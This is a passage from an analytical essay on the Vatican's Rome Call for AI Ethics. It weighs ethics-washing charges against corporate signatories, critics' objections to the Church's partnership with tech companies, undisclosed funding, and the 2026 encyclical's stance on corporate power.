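It is still hard to call this a breach. The cuts came before the signature, and the sentence about replacement is in the introduction, not in the six principles. The pledge about profit on the RenAIssance Foundation's website also covers jobs, but rules out gradually replacing workers only as the "sole goal" of AI. Salesforce could answer that it also wanted to serve customers faster and move its staff to better work, and almost any company could say something similar.

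Salesforce's job cuts in its support team were widely known by the time it signed the Rome Call on 27 October 2025. The RenAIssance Foundation's press release does not mention them, but it quotes Sabastian Niles of Salesforce on "trusted innovations like Agentforce", the product that had allowed the company to shrink that team. The signing, on Vatican premises, gave moral credit to a particular product while questions about the job cuts went unanswered in public.

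Pegoraro has come closest to answering the charge in his statement that day, although he made it to welcome a signatory rather than to answer a critic. He welcomed the step from principles to practice and said that companies such as Salesforce, with their resources and expertise, were "ideally positioned" to find concrete ways of applying the Call and could build ethics into AI from the design stage.

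This is a sensible reason for recruiting large companies. Mitchell reports that more than 12,500 companies were building on Agentforce by September 2025, so one good decision about its design could reach far more people than a university course. But Pegoraro did not name a solution that Salesforce would develop or a deadline for developing one. Salesforce's January 2026 article describes at length how AI changed the company's workforce but does not mention the Call.

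### Evidence that the Call changed anything

A signatory could settle much of this by publishing what it did differently because it signed. No company seems to have done so. IBM's 2024 article comes closest. It describes the company's ethics board, data tools and Granite family of AI models, but attributes none of them to the Call. After the Hiroshima event, the Holy See Press Office wrote that the technology leaders present had borne witness to the application of the principles. In the statements that followed, Smith spoke about the significance of Hiroshima, and IBM renewed its commitment.

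Pegoraro and Curzel, whose 2023 article describes the Call as a movement, offer other evidence of influence. They cite an online event in September 2020, at which the FAO, Microsoft and IBM discussed AI and food with the Academy, as a sign of interest in "concrete application". They also mention a 2021 presentation to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 32 governments. Both events show that the Academy could get important people to listen.

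The Stanford ranking has been cited as a sign of media impact, but Rome Call's announcement on the foundation's website treats Stanford's confirmation as "proof of the validity of the call's proposal". The ranking measured news coverage, which cannot establish that the proposal is valid. For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), a data company searched English-language news sites and blogs from 2020 and found 3,047 articles on AI ethics. The Vatican's plan came fourth among the topics, with 2.6% of the coverage, or about 80 articles. Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, came second, so a high rank did not imply approval. IBM's exit from facial recognition was a separate topic and came fifth, with 2.5%.

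Stanford HAI also warned against this sort of inference. Its researchers were surprised by how little data they found, and wrote that the field "generally lacks benchmarks" for relating public debate about technology to how the technology develops.

None of this proves ethics-washing. One would expect no documented change if Microsoft and IBM had signed cynically, but also if they already followed the principles. Proving ethics-washing would require evidence of motive, such as internal messages about the publicity value of signing, and of conduct that stayed at odds with the principles afterwards. Showing that the Call works would require much less evidence. One product that a company withdrew or redesigned, with a record showing that the Call was part of the reason, would be a start, and the companies hold such records.

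## The objection to the Church working with large technology companies

Some critics of the Rome Call object to the partnership itself. They think the Church would be making a mistake even if the six principles were precise and every company meant to keep them. Proving ethics-washing would require knowing what the companies wrote in private, but this objection does not. These critics disagree about what the mistake is, and some of their complaints are much better founded than others.

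### Whether AI is the Academy's subject

Shortly after the signing, Jay Richards, a Catholic writer at two conservative American institutes, argued in Mind Matters' *Why Does the Vatican Need Microsoft?* that Church bodies should make official statements only where they have special insight. When they make statements about broadband or AI, he says, they dilute what they say about abortion and sex slavery. He finds it odd that the Pontifical Academy for Life took the lead on AI when the Vatican also has a Pontifical Academy of Sciences. He does not object to Christians writing about AI, and he praises an evangelical statement from April 2019 for being theological rather than political, but he thinks the Call adds a few theological truisms to advice that is "sort of obvious".

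Richards is right that the Academy began with other subjects, but Pope Francis widened its remit in 2016, when he changed its statutes to cover human dignity at every stage of life and a "human ecology", according to Catholic News Service. Pegoraro defended this wider remit when he became president. In Religion News Service's *Pope Leo XIV wants to prioritize AI*, he called abortion and euthanasia two challenges facing the Church and added, "But there are also others." He also called criticism "unavoidable" on delicate topics, but he was talking about disputes over the Academy in general, not the Rome Call. Critics had accused the Academy of departing from Church teaching on contraception and euthanasia.

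The Academy's expertise is more relevant to some kinds of AI than to others. Pegoraro and Curzel (2023) discuss a Californian system for monitoring old people at home, which requires facial recognition and six cameras with sound recorders. A physician who has taught nursing ethics is well placed to judge that system, but has no such advantage with credit scores or police surveillance, which the Call also covers.

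### An "ecclesiastical version of regulatory capture"

Richards also asks why Microsoft and IBM would want the new forms of regulation that the text they signed encourages. He answers that large companies sometimes help governments write rules that hinder future competitors, and then defend the rules as good for public safety. He calls this cronyism or regulatory capture, and worries that the Academy's work on AI "represents an ecclesiastical version" of it.

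This objection is nearly the reverse of the ethics-washing charge. The Next Web feared that the Call would help companies put off binding law, whereas Richards feared it would help them get such law passed. Both fears could come true if the companies wanted a law mild enough for them to accept but expensive enough to deter smaller rivals. They could conceivably want such a law, but Richards does not identify one.

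"Capture" is also an imprecise term, because the Academy writes no rules and grants no licences. The companies could at most capture its endorsement. For that endorsement to shut out competitors, a legislature would have to pass a law because of it, and the law would have to burden small firms more than large ones. Facial recognition, the Call's only example of a technology that needs new rules, only partly supports Richards's argument. Microsoft had campaigned for a law on it, but IBM gave up its general-purpose product, which does not fit an attempt to shut out competitors.

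A milder objection, and one harder to dismiss, is that the Academy has a reason to be polite about the companies it hopes to recruit, even if nobody has paid it or asked it for anything. It wants the Call to spread, and signing is voluntary.

### Who was missing from the table

In *Vatican calls for ethics* (2020), the technology writer Marco Fioretti is "very happy" that the Academy issued the Call and thinks large companies should be directly involved. But he notes the Call's statement that it is essential "for all the needs affected by AI to be represented", and asks how the signing represented the weak and underprivileged. He wants "humbler stakeholders" to take part on the same level as the corporations. They might raise questions that a company selling AI has little reason to ask, such as whether anyone should collect certain data at all, or whether AI should replace human judgement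 in a given job.

The record largely supports Fioretti. The Italian government and the FAO could claim to speak for the public and for poor farmers, but no trade union, patients' group, charity or small developer signed on 28 February 2020. Many smaller organisations have since signed the finished text, but Microsoft and IBM had given the Academy feedback while it was drafting the text.

The RenAIssance Foundation's later research has been somewhat broader. For its study of AI and migration, the foundation planned to interview Germany's federal office for migrants and refugees, the Immigration Policy Lab and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. AlgorithmWatch is the sort of participant Fioretti had in mind. The foundation's list of planned interviewees, which may be incomplete, includes no organisation of migrants.

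Microsoft has also heard complaints about working with the Church. Brad Smith described them in a conversation with Benanti at the company's headquarters on 23 July 2024, reported in *Papal adviser, head of Microsoft talk ethics and AI* (McClenahan, 2024). Some people disagreed with Church teachings, and others thought a relationship with one religion was too narrow. Smith replied that the missions of the Church and Microsoft are both "universal" and embrace people from different backgrounds.

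The complaint about one religion was already out of date, since leaders of several others had signed in Hiroshima two weeks earlier. Smith's reply answers people who reject Church teachings less well. Someone who objects to the Church's position on abortion, for example, will not be reassured that Microsoft also serves everyone. He could have answered that the Call asks nobody to accept Catholic doctrine and takes its language on equality from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But that answer would have confirmed Richards's complaint that the Call contains too little Catholic thought, and the Academy can't satisfy both groups of critics.

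### What the companies want from the Vatican

Another objection is that companies use these contacts to influence what the Church says. Stancati, Hinshaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed nearly 30 executives, clergymen and others for *Pope Leo Warns Of Risks of AI*, an article in the Wall Street Journal. They report that technology leaders hoped to win over the Vatican's moral authority and "potentially steer its influence over governments and policymakers". This is the reporters' summary, and they do not quote an executive saying so.

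They also describe a conflict between the Vatican's aims and the companies'. The Vatican has pushed for a binding international treaty on AI, which some chief executives want to avoid, and a number of companies prefer voluntary guidelines. The Rome Call, the Academy's best-known document on AI, is a set of voluntary guidelines, so on this point it is closer to the companies' preference than to the Vatican's own policy.

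Paglia told the reporters that his staff were suspicious when Microsoft approached him in 2019. They warned him, "This guy wants the Vatican's stamp of approval," and said it might be about sales. Fioretti quotes the Academy's media manager, Fabrizio Mastrofini, who said before the signing that companies like Microsoft and IBM had contacted the Academy. These accounts make it fairly clear that the companies made contact first, whoever later proposed a joint document.

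Paglia met Smith anyway and recalled that it was "almost love at first sight". When he took Smith to meet Pope Francis soon after, there was no time for a full briefing, so Paglia introduced him as a lawyer who helped immigrants. This was true, since Smith had co-founded a charity that gives migrant children legal help. But Paglia said he could not just call Smith the president of Microsoft, because "I needed to make an emotional impact." A critic could cite this as a strong example of the danger that a churchman comes to like an executive and starts to promote him, which is a greater risk than a company buying the Church's favour.

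Years of meetings with technology executives did not dissuade Pope Francis from supporting binding rules, and in 2023 he called on governments to agree a binding treaty on AI. Smaller effects on the Church's position would be difficult to detect. Religion News Service's *Silicon Valley turns to Rome as Pope Leo XIV prepares AI encyclical* (2026) describes the Minerva Dialogues, a series of meetings between prelates and executives such as Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. Participants met under Chatham House rules, so they could not reveal who had said what.

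The companies also have access to the Vatican outside the Rome Call. Politico's *Silicon Valley Takes Its AI Pitch to Pope Leo* (2026), based on interviews with seven people, describes a "quiet lobbying push" before the pope's encyclical on AI. On 29 April 2026, representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon briefly met Pope Leo, then spent hours discussing child protection with Paolo Ruffini, the Vatican's head of communications, at the French embassy to the Holy See. Father Éric Salobir, the Dominican who led the group, chairs the executive committee of a foundation whose members include Google, Palantir and Qualcomm.

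None of the three companies at that meeting had signed the Call, and Politico's account of the meeting does not mention the Academy. Such meetings could continue even if the Academy abandoned the Call. For anyone worried about corporate access to the Vatican, private meetings are probably a bigger concern than a public document with a list of signatories.

### Who pays for the foundation and its events

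Funding would be more direct evidence about independence than meetings, but little information about it is public. The RenAIssance Foundation's website gives bank details for donations but does not name donors. The foundation's mission report for October 2022 to October 2023 lists activities but no income, spending or donors. The companies that signed the Call may pay for much of the foundation's work or for none of it, and the lack of disclosure is not evidence either way.

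The companies have given some documented help in kind. IBM co-organised the 2022 university summit, held at a Notre Dame laboratory named after the company. That year, Smith also promoted three videos about the Call on his personal social media accounts. The Holy See Press Office did not say who paid for the 2024 Hiroshima signing. It named four promoters, all of them religious: the Academy, Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate.

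The most recent case involves Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm. On 25 May 2026, the Academy held a conference at the Lateran Palace in Rome on AI, ageing populations and changes in employment. It organised the event "in collaboration with Deloitte Central Mediterranean", according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026). Fabio Pompei, chief executive of Deloitte Central Mediterranean, spoke in the opening session alongside Pegoraro and the head of the FAO. The foundation's account mentions no sponsorship or sum of money, so it is unclear whether Deloitte contributed funds, staff, research or just a speaker.

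Deloitte advises employers on using AI and reorganising their workforces, so it had a commercial interest in the subject regardless of how much it contributed. That is no reason to exclude it, since it presumably knows the subject well. But Pegoraro told the conference that anyone discussing governance, capital and work has to ask "who is guiding these processes". The Academy could answer that question about its own events by publishing what each partner gave, which would help the Academy if the sums are small.

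### Pegoraro on partners and "Big Companies"

Pegoraro makes his case for partnership in the 2023 article, which does not respond to any critic. He and Curzel write that sharing aspirations such as dignity and justice with "partners capable of making the difference" is "a fundamental first step". The reasoning is that companies build most AI systems, so anyone who wants different systems must persuade or compel them, and the Academy cannot compel anybody.

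The same article draws heavily on Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard Business School professor and severe critic of the industry. Her term "surveillance capitalism" describes a business model in which companies gather data on people's behaviour, often without their knowledge, and profit from predicting and influencing what they do. Pegoraro and Curzel repeat her charge that the AI giants, starting with Google, find data that users had chosen to keep private. They also cite her account of a Facebook document about identifying when a teenager needs a "confidence boost" and is most vulnerable to certain advertising.

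After three years of partnership, Pegoraro was still willing to criticise technology companies, but the companies criticised in the article, Google and Facebook, had not signed the Call. Microsoft and IBM appear only as signatories and partners, although Zuboff's book also discusses Microsoft's move into the same business. One article can't establish a pattern, and the authors may have chosen the best-known examples, but the lack of criticism of Microsoft and IBM is what one would expect if partnership made it awkward to criticise the partners.

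When Catholic News Service asked Pegoraro in July 2025 to name the biggest AI issue, he chose the management of data and "the objectives of the so-called 'Big Companies'". He said that the wealth of big industries is now the data people put on the internet, and he wanted a global debate and "a grand coalition aimed at the respect of data". He named no company, but the news agency added a note listing Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, so its readers would have taken the remark to include Microsoft, a signatory of the Rome Call.

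Three months later he welcomed Salesforce, which makes software that businesses use to manage customer data. Wanting limits on companies is consistent with inviting them to behave better in the meantime. Neither statement covers what the Academy would do if the company whose objectives worried it had signed the Call.

### Father McGuire's defence of dialogue

The fullest defence of working with technology companies comes from Father Brendan McGuire, a former engineer who is now a parish priest in Silicon Valley. He advises the Vatican on technology but does not speak for the Academy. According to Politico, the AI company Anthropic credited him and Bishop Paul Tighe, a Vatican official, as outside contributors to the "constitution" it published in January 2026, which sets out the values meant to guide its Claude models.

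McGuire spoke to journalists on 25 May 2026, after Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah had helped present the encyclical. As Crux reports, he said that people at AI companies were frightened by some of what they were building and had asked for partnership, and that refusing would be "morally reprehensible". He accepted that good intentions are not always enough, but said that the companies "are building our future with or without us" and that the Church should try to influence the technology now, while it is still malleable. He compared critics of such contacts to people in Northern Ireland who treated anyone who talked to the enemy as an enemy.

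The argument from timing is good, since the Church would have less influence if it waited until companies had settled how their systems work. McGuire's comparison with Northern Ireland is a good argument for talking to opponents, but it is weaker support for the Rome Call. The Rome Call has no equivalent to the specific steps the parties committed to in the 1998 peace agreement, or to the independent commission that checked whether the paramilitaries gave up their weapons.

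Olah's invitation raised the same objection that Paglia's staff had made to Smith. *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) reports that some critics saw it as a papal stamp of approval for Anthropic. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute disagreed, comparing the invitation to an audience with a head of state, which is not an endorsement. A Vatican official told reporters that the Vatican had only one place to offer and that choosing one company did not mean rejecting the others.

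Boyd's comparison works reasonably well for an invitation to speak, because the pope and his guest can say different things, but less well for the Rome Call, because the president of the Academy and the president of Microsoft signed the same text.

### Whether the encyclical is gentler on companies

Most of the signs in Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) suggest that a decade of friendly contact with technology companies has not softened the Church's view of corporate power. The encyclical titles its chapter on AI "Technology and dominance" and includes a section on "digital power". Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) says the letter takes "direct aim at the power of Big Tech" and asks for stricter national and international regulation of AI companies.

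Winfield and colleagues report that Leo repeatedly attacks the concentration of power and data in a few private hands. He writes that it is "not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract" and asks for robust laws and independent oversight. He also thinks that making AI more moral is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". This is close to Fioretti's complaint about who took part in 2020. Leo writes that the pursuit of greater profits "cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs", which is firmer than the RenAIssance Foundation's objection to AI whose *sole* goal is profit.

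Olah welcomed the criticism and said the world needs "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". The response was gracious, but a company can welcome general criticism of its industry without giving anything up.

The encyclical is good evidence that partnership has not silenced the pope. It is weaker evidence about the Academy, because the Vatican declined to say who contributed to the letter. Nobody can know what Leo would have written if the Church had not worked with technology companies. Partnership may have had more effect on the Rome Call, which contains no comparable criticism of concentrated private power. Microsoft and IBM probably would not have signed it if it had.

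There is a similar gap on military AI. In 2025 Pegoraro told Religion News Service that the Call opposed military use of AI, but none of its six principles mentions military use, and Microsoft was working for the Pentagon when it signed. Leo, who did not need companies to sign what he wrote, said it is "not permissible" to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI.
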